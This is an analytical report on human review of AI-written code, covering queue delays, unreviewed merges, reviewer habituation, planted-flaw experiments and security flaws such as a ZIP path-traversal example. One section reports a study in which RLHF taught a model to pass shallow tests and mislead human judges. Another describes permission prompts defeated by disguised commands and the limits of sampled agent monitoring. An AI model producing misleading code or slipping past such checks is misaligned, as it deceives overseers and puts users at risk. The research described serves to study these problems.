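A reviewer's load depends on the size of changes as well as their number. LinearB, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams, finds that AI-assisted changes are 2.6 times larger at the 75th percentile, the size that three quarters of changes fall below. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of projects on GitHub, also found that commits written wholly or partly by agents were larger than those written by people alone. But Pipeline Mag reports that Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the size of pull requests after firms adopted agents.

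The totals in the table support Chen and Stratton's result. With 30% more lines spread over 23% more pull requests, the average pull request would be about 6% longer. The November figures of 44% and 36% also give about 6%. This is a rough check, because some code may reach a project without a pull request.

The findings are compatible because LinearB compared changes made with AI to other changes, while Chen and Stratton compared whole firms before and after adoption. If agents write one change in ten, and those changes are 2.6 times as long as the rest, the firm's average change is only 16% longer than it would be without them. An increase that small could be hard to detect when the length of changes varies so much.

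Developers may also give agents the few long, repetitive tasks their team always had, such as renaming something across hundreds of files. The AI-assisted changes would then be long, but the firm's average change length would stay the same. Agents could also make small repairs that nobody bothered with before. A team would then have more long changes and more short ones, with much the same average.

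Reviewers can face harder reading even when the average is unchanged. If a typical change grows from 100 lines to 260, it passes the 200-line mark above which reviewers in SmartBear's study at Cisco found fewer defects per thousand lines. A team with many one-line repairs and a few very large changes may have the same average as before, while most of the risk is in the very large ones.

Teams can also control the size of their changes. Jellyfish reports that its own developers who used Bugbot, an AI reviewer, submitted changes 82% smaller than those of colleagues who did not. This does not prove that Bugbot caused the difference, since developers who like small changes may have been more likely to try it.

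### More code, worse code or stricter rules

Pipeline Mag concludes from the unchanged size that the main problem is the quality of the code, not its volume. On this view, reviewers are slower because agents hand them less finished work. If so, better agents would reduce the delay more than hiring more reviewers would. More reviewing time would relieve the delay if volume were the cause.

But the number of changes matters separately from their size, and a 23% increase in number could produce the whole delay without any fall in quality. Suppose a team can complete 100 reviews a week, and the number of changes it receives each week rises from 59 to 73. In the simple queue described earlier, the average time from submission to finished review grows by about half, close to the 49% that Chen and Stratton measured. Most firms will not fit this example exactly, but it shows that a moderate rise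 in volume can cause a delay of that size.

Revisions also add to the load. Suppose each request for revision leads to one more reading. Before adoption, 13 of every 100 changes were sent back, so reviewers did 113 readings. Afterwards there are 123 changes and a quarter of them are sent back, so reviewers do about 154 readings, or 36% more. If the revision rate had stayed at 13%, the increase would have been 23%. On these assumptions, the larger number of changes accounts for more of the extra reading than the higher revision rate does.

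Jellyfish says that after its own team turned on Bugbot, the same developers more than doubled their output and reviewers requested 39% fewer revisions. Changes still took longer to get through, which the company attributes to more of them competing for reviewers' attention. The evidence comes from one team at a company with an interest in the subject, but the delay is hard to explain by falling quality.

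A higher volume of changes gives reviewers no reason to send back a larger share of them, so the increase in that share may well mean that the code was worse. However, an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, and Jellyfish summarised it as showing that code quality did not seem to suffer.

Stricter rules are another possibility. The junior engineer in Chen and Stratton's interviews said their company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. A rule like that lengthens the wait and probably produces more requests for revision, even if the code is no worse than before. It also reduces the number of people who can approve a change, so the rule itself creates a shortage of review capacity. The interview describes only one company, and it is unknown how many others have made such rules.

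The rise in comments is weaker evidence than it looks because AI tools wrote 23% of review comments in the August data, according to Pipeline Mag. If the 35% increase includes those comments, and AI tools wrote hardly any before firms adopted agents, then comments by people rose by only about 4% per change. People may be reading no more closely than before. Bodkin and colleagues found human comments thinning in public projects, which makes this a serious possibility.

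The best way to separate these causes would be to give experienced reviewers a random mixture of human and AI-written changes, matched for size and difficulty, without telling them which was which. If they sent back more of the AI-written changes, that would mean the AI-written code was worse. If they treated both alike, the extra revisions at Chen and Stratton's firms would more likely come from stricter rules or suspicion of AI.

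Chen and Stratton measured how long reviewers took and what they asked for, but not how many wrong changes they approved. Their data therefore can't show whether the reviewers were competent. A reviewer who spends an extra day on a change and then approves a plausible but wrong patch would look as careful as one who spends the day finding the fault.

### Limits beyond review

Review is also only one of several human tasks in turning an idea into a working product. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that writing and testing code take up 25 to 35% of the development process. The rest is review, working out what the software should do, debugging, meetings and documentation.

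Suppose writing code takes 30% of a team's time and agents reduce that to nothing. The remaining work still takes 70% of the original time, so the team can produce at most 43% more. If review takes another 10 to 15%, as Monperrus estimates, and also becomes instant, the ceiling rises to between 67 and 82%. The team still could not double its output, because people would have to decide what to build and diagnose faults.

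This calculation counts hours of work but not waiting time, so it probably understates the benefit of faster review. A change that takes 20 minutes to read may wait two days for a reviewer, and other work may depend on it. Still, the calculation is a reason to doubt that review explains the whole gap between code and finished work. The direct evidence that review contributes to the gap is the longer wait for a reviewer. The small rise in resolved Jira issues could have many other causes.

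More software is already reaching the public through app stores. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. But total use of the new apps in their first three months did not increase, and the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps were not very good or people had no attention to spare for them, and the data cannot show which. Many probably came from people working alone, who had no reviewer to wait for, and faster code review would not have increased the apps' use.

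## How often AI-written changes are merged without careful human reading

When a team receives more changes than it can read, it can let them wait, restrict what comes in, read each one less closely, or merge some without any human reader. Many teams probably do several of these at once. Only the first two maintain the standard of review, but they slow the team down. The other two are harder to detect, because a hurried approval looks the same in the records as a careful one.

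### Letting changes wait

Changes began to wait longer in public projects, as they did at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge an agent-written change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. For human-written changes, it rose from about five hours to eight. The 20-minute median suggests that many agent-written changes in the early months never waited in a queue.

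*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, 38% said reviews had become slower since AI tools arrived, and 25% said reviews had become faster. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe they are short of reviewers.

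### Restricting what comes in

Open-source maintainers can reject contributions, as OCaml's did with the 13,000-line change, but formal rules on AI use are still uncommon. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

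Individual reviewers set their own conditions. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 78% reported that more changes had needed review since AI-written ones became common. Two thirds wanted automatic checks to pass before they would start reviewing an AI-written change, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% applied the same criteria regardless of author, and 13% left AI-written changes until last. The most common reason for postponing or skipping an AI-written change was a vague, generic description (65%), ahead of large size and missing tests (51% each).

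Conditions like these make the person submitting the change explain what the code is for and whether anyone has tried it, so the reviewer doesn't have to work that out. Some respondents wanted firmer limits, such as a cap on open changes or a rule that contributors must discuss an idea before sending code.

Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automatic checks. For a refactor, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 52% were likely to accept a person's version and 20% an AI-written one. For security-sensitive code the figures were 8% and 5%, so most reviewers wanted an explanation regardless of who wrote the code. The survey always asked about human-written changes first and worded the two questions differently, which may exaggerate the gap between human-written and AI-written changes.

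Restrictions can be hard on newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite research on 294 projects which estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. Either stricter maintainers or weaker submissions could explain the drop. They also cite an older finding that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular projects but wrote less than 2% of the commits. A project that excludes newcomers therefore loses little code now, but it may lose future reviewers.

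A company can hardly refuse changes from its own engineers, so it tends to restrict who may approve them, as with the senior-approval rule that a junior engineer described to Chen and Stratton. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, authorisation rules or database structure should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote them. This protects the riskiest code but gives more work to the people who are hardest to replace.

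### Merging without a human reader

Much of the evidence on unreviewed changes comes from AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan released in 2025. It contains more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests, each labelled as written by a person or a coding agent. The agents include OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers mostly use the projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. The data on agents' changes cover about seven months, ending in the summer of 2025.

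*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) checked which changes had recorded reviews and whether people took part in them.

| Changes examined by Duma and colleagues | Number | No recorded review | Only AI reviewers | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, all popular projects | 33,596 | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| Agent-written, projects with both kinds of change | 9,616 | 29% | 41% | 30% |
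| Human-written, projects with both kinds of change | 5,574 | 35% | 35% | 31% |

Across all popular projects, people visibly took part in reviewing only 16% of agent-written changes. But in projects with both agent-written and human-written changes in the dataset, people took part in reviewing about 30% of each. The choice of project seems to matter more than whether an agent wrote the code. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agent-written changes had no recorded review, perhaps because many of those projects have only one active developer.

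Much of this code never went into use, because the sample includes changes that projects rejected or left open. Duma and colleagues also had to count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer read and approved it without commenting.

Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects in AIDev merged 68% of the changes that only people had reviewed and 45% of those that only AI had reviewed. If the 45% rate also held in Duma and colleagues' sample, projects there merged about a tenth of all agent-written changes with an AI as the only visible reviewer. Chowdhury and Ferdous attribute the lower rate to weak feedback from AI reviewers. It might also be lower because maintainers give their attention to the changes they already want.

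Agents hardly ever merge changes themselves. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found only 54 cases, or 0.24% of merged changes, and in 33 of them a person had completed a review first. So a person nearly always makes the final decision, or has set up a rule that makes it automatically, but may not have read the code.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the histories of 364 merged agent-written changes from AIDev, after excluding changes that only bots had reviewed. In 79% of cases they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or edited the code. Reviewers asked the agent for revisions in 8% and made corrections themselves in another 8%. The rest were unclear.

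How often reviewers visibly stepped in varied widely by agent. They did so on 29 of 49 changes by Copilot, but on only 1 of 167 by Codex. Codex's code is unlikely to have been that much better. Peralta and colleagues point to differences in the projects' rules and habits. Developers may also have read and corrected some agents' work before they opened the pull request, and GitHub would not show this.

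Practice has changed since AIDev's data ended. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of projects merging every agent-written change without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, alongside the fall in unreviewed agent-written changes described earlier.

But in many of the reviews that do take place, the only person involved is the one who set the agent to work. In the average project in Agarwal and colleagues' sample, somebody else took part in the review of about 25% of merged agent-written changes, compared with 48% of human-written ones. The fall in unreviewed changes is less reassuring if the developer who instructed the agent counts as the author. Knowing what the change was supposed to do helps that developer review it, but they may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

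### Reading less closely

When people do take part in review, they spend some of their effort managing the agent. In the projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, Duma and colleagues classified 26% of human comments on agent-written changes as instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human-written changes. They also counted brief comments such as "thanks" and "looks good to me" as human review.

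*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were questions about its purpose or design, compared with only 17% for agent-written code. Reviewers more often told the agent what to change without explaining the problem. This may save time, but asking why the code works as it does is one way reviewers find faults in it.

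*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people become less careful as they review more agent-written code. The researchers followed 400 reviewers in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes, and compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews. The approval rate rose from 30% to 37%, and the median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, the average number of comments attached to specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

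Yu and colleagues think that reviewers with a growing workload fell into a habit of approving changes. The changes had not become shorter. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 38% in January 2025 to 29% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

Better code would produce much the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more often and write less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that approval depended more on how many agent-written changes a person had reviewed than on the date, which counts against steady improvement in the agents as the explanation. However, some of these reviewers were probably also giving the agents their tasks, and they may have learned which tasks agents do well. The longer delay shows that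 changes waited, but it is little evidence of how long anyone spent reading them.

Agarwal and colleagues found a rise in human review, which they regard as the opposite of Yu and colleagues' result. Both results could be right, since a project can assign a reader to more of its changes while each reader pays less attention. Bodkin and colleagues found a steady rate of formal review but far fewer comments per thousand lines, which is consistent with this explanation.

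In the LeadDev survey, according to Kerner, 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26% said they were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as human-written code. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests, which automatic checks had usually already confirmed.

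Lack of time is part of the reason. Gill told Kerner that people skim because nobody can read such large changes line by line and still do the rest of their job. But only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the wider system, and 68% said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. More time would help reviewers gain this knowledge, but not immediately.

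### How companies divide the work between people and AI

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. Zhong and colleagues found few cases of AI reviewing agent-written code in public projects, but in 94% of them the same agent had written the code. An agent that misreads a task when writing code may well misread it again when reviewing. Three quarters of the survey's respondents said a person always or usually verified what an AI reviewer flagged. This catches false alarms but not the faults that the AI reviewer misses, because those never reach the person.

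Gill told Kerner that most low-risk changes to CodeRabbit's own code go into use without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Anyone who skips review for a risky change must have a person check their later work until their defect record improves. This saves reviewing time, but it depends on engineers correctly judging the risk of a change before anyone else has looked at it.

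Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states that the company formally requires people to review code before it enters shared codebases. Those codebases hold some of its research code and the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly to develop models or run its infrastructure. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects.

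Human checks are weaker while the agent is still working. Anthropic reports that most of its employees who use Claude Code let it edit files and run simple commands without asking each time. Other commands usually need a person's approval, but Anthropic found that this gave little protection even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It suggests that people probably become less cautious because they almost never find anything malicious. Yu and colleagues suspect the same kind of habituation in code review.

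To make up for limited human review, Anthropic also uses a model to look for harmful actions in a sample of what its coding agents do. The model raises roughly 10,000 flags a week. Other models filter and summarise the flagged cases, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, so human review is limited here too.

A requirement for human review does not show how closely people read. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* says that reviews and approvals "still have humans in the loop" but that agents also drive them. That could describe a person who reads every line or one who reads only an AI reviewer's summary. Anthropic has identified code review as a growing bottleneck, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*.

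### Why public projects and companies look so different

The AIDev studies found many agent-written changes with no visible review, while the firms Chen and Stratton studied took longer over reviews and wrote more comments. The findings differ partly because AIDev's data end in the summer of 2025, before the drop in unreviewed changes that Agarwal and colleagues measured, while the firms' data run to August 2026. AIDev is therefore a poor guide to current practice, even in public projects.

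The samples also include different kinds of people. As noted earlier, firms that pay for engineering analytics are likely to be disciplined, but surveys have a selection problem too. Many of the developers Rahman and colleagues invited had already posted review comments in public projects, so people who merge agents' work without commenting were less likely to be surveyed. This may be why reviewers appear demanding in the survey while GitHub records show so many quick merges.

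Whether a change gets reviewed may also depend on the stakes, which vary both between and within projects. A company whose service fails may lose customers, while a fault in a hobby project may harm nobody. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agent-written test changes had no human review, compared with 41% of refactors and 25% of bug fixes. A bad test can let faults through in every later change that relies on it, even if giving tests less attention seems sensible when reviewers' time is limited. One reviewer told Rahman and colleagues that they used to glance over new tests but now gave them maximum scrutiny, because AI-written tests often miss important cases while appearing to cover everything.

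Reviewing only the difficult changes could make reviews look more thorough. Suppose a team receives 50 simple changes that draw one comment each and 50 difficult ones that draw five each, for an average of three comments per change. If the team stops reviewing the simple changes, the average for reviewed changes rises 67%, to five, although nobody is reading more closely and half the changes now go unread. Average review time would rise for the same reason. It is unknown whether this happened at Chen and Stratton's firms, but longer reviews and more comments do not rule it out.

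The number of comments is a weak measure of how carefully someone reviewed the code. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed agent-written code, or about 2.0 comments instead of 1.8 on their figures, and the count includes the agents' replies. One exchange ran to 16 turns because the agent was unreliable. It offered to open a separate pull request but turned out to be unable to, and the reviewer complained that it should have mentioned this before offering. The length of that exchange doesn't show how well the reviewer had read the code. A maintainer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment at all.

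The number of faults that reviewers miss would be a better measure, but few companies collect it. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracked defects that reached users, and 24% said it tracked no measures of code review.

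## Why reviewers approve plausible but wrong patches

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of leading coding agents' patches that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. In the paper's own experiments, AI reviewers approved at least 45% of the wrong patches they saw. The best evidence on why reviewers miss faults comes from experiments in which researchers planted the faults.

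### Judging a change by how it looks

A reviewer with twenty changes to get through can't work out the logic of each one, so they look for signs that the author was careful, such as tidy code, a clear and confident description, and passing tests. These signs are useful with human authors, because someone who chooses good names and explains the change has often thought about awkward inputs too. But a language model can produce tidy code and a confident description whether or not the logic is right.

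A reviewer who skims tidy-looking changes is assuming that wrong changes look tidy less often than right ones. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes are wrong, and that when people write them, 90% of the right changes look tidy but only 45% of the wrong ones do. About 5% of the tidy changes are then wrong, half the overall rate. Now suppose an agent writes the changes and is wrong just as often, but 95% of its changes look tidy whether they are right or wrong. Then 10% of the tidy changes are wrong, so tidiness no longer helps the reviewer decide which changes to skim. If the reviewer skims every tidy change and skimming catches nothing, the number of wrong changes let through per 100 rises from four or five to nine or ten.

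Those numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that neat code can be unsound. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code written by people with code generated by three language models. The models' code was generally simpler but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. Newer models may well do better.

A patch's description can also mislead reviewers. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research showing that people rely more on an AI's recommendations when they come with explanations, even wrong ones. Passing tests are weaker evidence when the agent also wrote the tests, because the tests may rest on the same misunderstanding as the code.

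Many reviewers say they review AI-written code differently. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports more answers from what appears to be the same survey of 239 practitioners described earlier. For human-written changes, 53% listed trusting the author's reasoning among the ways they check difficult logic, while for AI-written changes only 15% listed trusting the code if the tests pass. Asked what most often convinces them to approve, 41% named tests of the risky behaviour when a person wrote the code, but only 24% did when an AI wrote it. The share who said they had to reason through all the critical cases themselves was 29% for human-written code and 55% for AI-written code.

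These are accounts of what people believe they do. Reasoning through every critical case is also the task a reviewer short of time is least able to do, and it covers only the cases the reviewer thinks of.

### A change that reads well and fails

Suppose a company asks an agent for a function that lets employees book vacation days, and the agent writes this:

```python
def book_vacation(employee, days):
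    """Book vacation days and return the remaining balance."""
    if days > employee.balance:
        raise ValueError("Not enough vacation days left")
    employee.balance -= days
    return employee.balance
```

The agent adds two tests, and both pass. One books 5 days for an employee who has 20 and checks that 15 remain. The other asks for 25 days and checks that the function rejects the request. Together, they run every line of the function.

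Now an employee books −5 days. Since −5 is not greater than 20, the function accepts the request. It then subtracts −5 from the balance, which adds 5, and the employee has 25 days of vacation. To prevent this, the function also needs to refuse any number below 1.

Every line in the function is reasonable, the names are accurate, and the error message is helpful. But the function doesn't check for negative numbers, and a reviewer will notice this only by thinking of an input that nobody has mentioned. Reading the six lines more slowly may not help, because nobody takes a negative number of days off, so such an input doesn't come to mind.

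### What reviewers find with and without a warning

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) planted a very similar flaw. They recruited 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines to a system for managing employees' vacations. In the version that 66 of them reviewed, the program accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

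The other 80 received a version with an SQL injection, a textbook vulnerability in which the program inserts whatever a user types into a database command, so an attacker can type their own command. Both flaws come from a failure to check input and have much the same remedy.

After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

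| Planted flaw | Found in the first review | Found only after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Negative quantity (66 reviewers) | 21% | 11% | 68% |

Reviewers were far better at finding the flaw they might have seen in a textbook. Most of those who spotted the SQL injection only after the warning said they had needed a reminder to think about security. They knew enough to find the flaw but had been looking for something else.

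Reviewers were significantly more likely to find the vulnerability if they reviewed code often or habitually thought about vulnerabilities when writing code, but not if they spent longer on the first review. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug. Eight people who missed the negative quantity said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability, so finding one fault can evidently lead reviewers to stop looking for others.

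A second experiment tested the reminder directly. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review a 160-line change for registering users on a website, and told them all to assume the tests passed. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

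Of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, only one (3%) found the password leak and seven (21%) noticed the problem with MD5. Of the 41 asked to focus on security, 46% found the leak and 61% found the MD5 problem. Two other groups received a checklist as well as this request, and one of the checklists was short and tailored to this change. Neither group did significantly better than the one that received only the request.

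The group without instructions was the closest to ordinary review, and it did badly. The assurance about tests may have made people less careful, but the experiment can't show whether it did because every group received the assurance.

Asking reviewers to look for security flaws takes only a sentence, but it directs their attention to one sort of fault, possibly at the expense of others. In the 2021 experiment, nobody who looked again after the warning found the ordinary bug. A team that wants reviewers to look properly for security flaws, wrong calculations and lost data may need them to read the change several times, which uses up review capacity.

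Both experiments used code the researchers had written, and the participants were volunteers who earned a five-dollar donation to charity. Reviewers at work might find more problems if they know the codebase and have to fix it when it breaks, or fewer if they have thirty other changes waiting.

### When training makes wrong code harder to catch

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings, can reward the model for being convincing as well as for being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it.

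The programming experiment used a small model and a collection of difficult problems, with an average of 34 tests per problem to check whether a solution was correct. A pilot study showed that people usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests. Training therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program, could run it and write tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it.

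| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgements that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

After training, the model was barely better at solving the problems, but the students approved its programs 14 percentage points more often. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort does not explain the result. The false acceptance rates cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the trained model attempting harder problems does not explain it either.

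After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer small, named functions. The students couldn't follow them, so they relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a student had written. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

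This is an old result. The model was tiny by today's standards, the judges were students, and the tasks were self-contained puzzles. For the programming task, the reward came from simple tests chosen to imitate human judgement, so the experiment shows what happens when a model learns to pass a shallow check. When the researchers rewarded the model for full correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. Training coding agents with thorough tests may therefore avoid much of the problem.

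The students also used more than nine of their ten minutes on average. More time might have let them work through the tangled logic, so the experiment can't separate a lack of time from a lack of competence.

A later experiment supports the finding about tangled code. Singh, Sovrano, Hellendoorn and Bacchelli (2026), as described by Rahman and colleagues, asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept proposed code revisions. The developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling a revision as AI-written or human-written made no detectable difference.

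Reviewers may therefore miss errors in complex code and neat code for different reasons. They give up on following code that is too complex and rely on other evidence, while neat code may not seem to need close study. Insisting on small, readable changes addresses the first problem but not the second, which the vacation function illustrates.

### Whether people look harder at AI-written code

If reviewers distrust AI-written code as much as they say, they might make up for its misleading appearance by reading it more carefully. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones between participants.

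Participants' eyes rested longer on a passage when it carried the label, by up to 60% for more complex code. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers interpret as a sign that participants read it no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

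Knowing that a model wrote the code may make reviewers check it more carefully. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) found that participants who knew this searched through the code more and did better at checking and repairing it. However, their task was to fix code they knew might be faulty, which encourages more suspicion than a routine approval.

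None of these experiments measured how many wrong changes people approve under their normal workload. The participants had one task and no backlog, and they knew that researchers were observing them. A company could estimate the false acceptance rate under ordinary working conditions by planting known faults in its reviewers' real queue and removing any they approve before the code is released, though this would take up some of its scarce reviewing time.

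### How AI suggestions use up attention

Meta has run randomized trials on reviewers doing their normal work, but it measured their time, not their accuracy. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes a tool that drafts code to address a reviewer's comment, such as a request to handle a missing value. The programmer who submitted the change can then apply the draft with a click.

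In the first trial, in October and November 2024, some reviewers saw these drafts and others did not. When reviewers saw the drafts, changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at the changes. Engineers explained that they felt obliged to check the AI's code before accepting the change, although the drafts were meant to help the author.

In the second trial, Meta collapsed the drafts on the reviewer's screen, so reviewers could choose whether to open them. Authors still saw them. Reviews no longer took significantly longer than those without drafts, and authors applied about the same share of the suggested fixes as before.

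The trials show that material on a reviewer's screen takes up attention even when someone else is supposed to handle it. If AI tools add summaries, warnings and proposed fixes to every change, reviewers may have less time for the change itself.

But the trials don't show which arrangement led to better code. Reviewers who spent longer may have caught bad fixes, which would justify the delay. Collapsing the drafts left authors to check them, and Meta did not report whether more faults got through as a result. A team that judged its review process only by speed would prefer the second design even if it led to worse code.

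*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The AI's comments redirected their attention, and they found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. They also saved no time. Reviewers who follow an AI's comments may end up looking where the AI has already looked.

### Which mistakes more time would fix

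The two flaws in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues help separate a lack of time from a lack of competence. Reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the password leak, and those interrupted for longer were more likely to miss it. Neither review time nor interruption time was significantly linked to finding the MD5 problem. Careful people may take longer, so this doesn't prove that more time helps reviewers find leaks, but the reviewers' own explanations fit the same pattern. Those without instructions who missed the leak mostly said they had been concentrating on something else or had overlooked the line. For MD5, the most common explanation was that they lacked the knowledge.

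A reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe won't see a problem when its name appears in code. Reviewers can also miss violations of rules from outside software if they don't know those rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on several such faults. In one, a program scheduled aircraft maintenance only when a plane had reached its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, although the rule requires it when either limit is reached. The code is clear and consistent, and only someone who knows the rule can tell that it's wrong. Of Rahman and colleagues' respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing project context or rules of this kind, while 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't.

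With unlimited time, a reviewer could read the maintenance manual or ask an engineer, but only if they suspected there was something to look up. The earlier rough test, whether the reviewer would find the fault with unlimited time, therefore depends on what prompts them to keep looking. If a written specification stated the maintenance rule, the reviewer wouldn't need to know it already and would have the much easier task of comparing two sentences.

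The 2021 results suggest that the balance varies greatly by flaw. Nearly half of the people who had missed the SQL injection found it after a general warning, so they had the skill but hadn't used it. Only 13% of those who had missed the negative quantity found it after the warning. Hiring more reviewers with the same habits would do little about that flaw. A colleague who always asks what happens with a negative number would catch it, and so would a program that called the vacation function with random whole numbers and checked that nobody's vacation balance went up.

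## Security flaws in AI-written code

A feature can work for everyone who uses it as intended and still let an attacker take over the server. Users tend to notice and report ordinary bugs, but a vulnerability may cause no trouble until someone looks for it. For a reviewer, satisfied users and passing tests are therefore weak evidence that the code is safe.

### An importer that works and is open to attack

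Suppose a company wants its customers to upload documents in a ZIP archive, and an agent writes this function to unpack them:

```python
def import_archive(archive, folder):
    """Unpack an uploaded archive into the import folder."""
    for name in archive.namelist():
        if name.endswith("/"):
            continue  # skip entries that are only folders
        target = os.path.join(folder, name)
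        os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
        with open(target, "wb") as file:
            file.write(archive.read(name))
```

Each file in an archive has a name, which may include folders. If the import folder is `/srv/imports`, a file named `reports/may.pdf` ends up at `/srv/imports/reports/may.pdf`. The function correctly handles archives that customers make with normal software, so a test that uploads one and checks for the files will pass.

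But an attacker can give a file inside an archive any name. In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above". A file named `../app/login.py` gets the path `/srv/imports/../app/login.py`, which leads to `/srv/app/login.py`. If the company keeps its own program in `/srv/app` and the function has permission to write there, the function replaces the login page with the attacker's code.

A hurried fix that only checks whether the path starts with `/srv/imports` would fail, because the attacker's path starts that way. A safe version first works out where the path leads, then checks that the destination is inside the folder. A reviewer has to think of the hostile file name and know that the obvious check doesn't stop it.

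### Early findings on Copilot and its users

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, 89 unfinished programs to complete. They designed each one so that a simple working answer could contain a particular security flaw, and they described the scenarios as artificial. About 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable. A 2023 replication, cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%.

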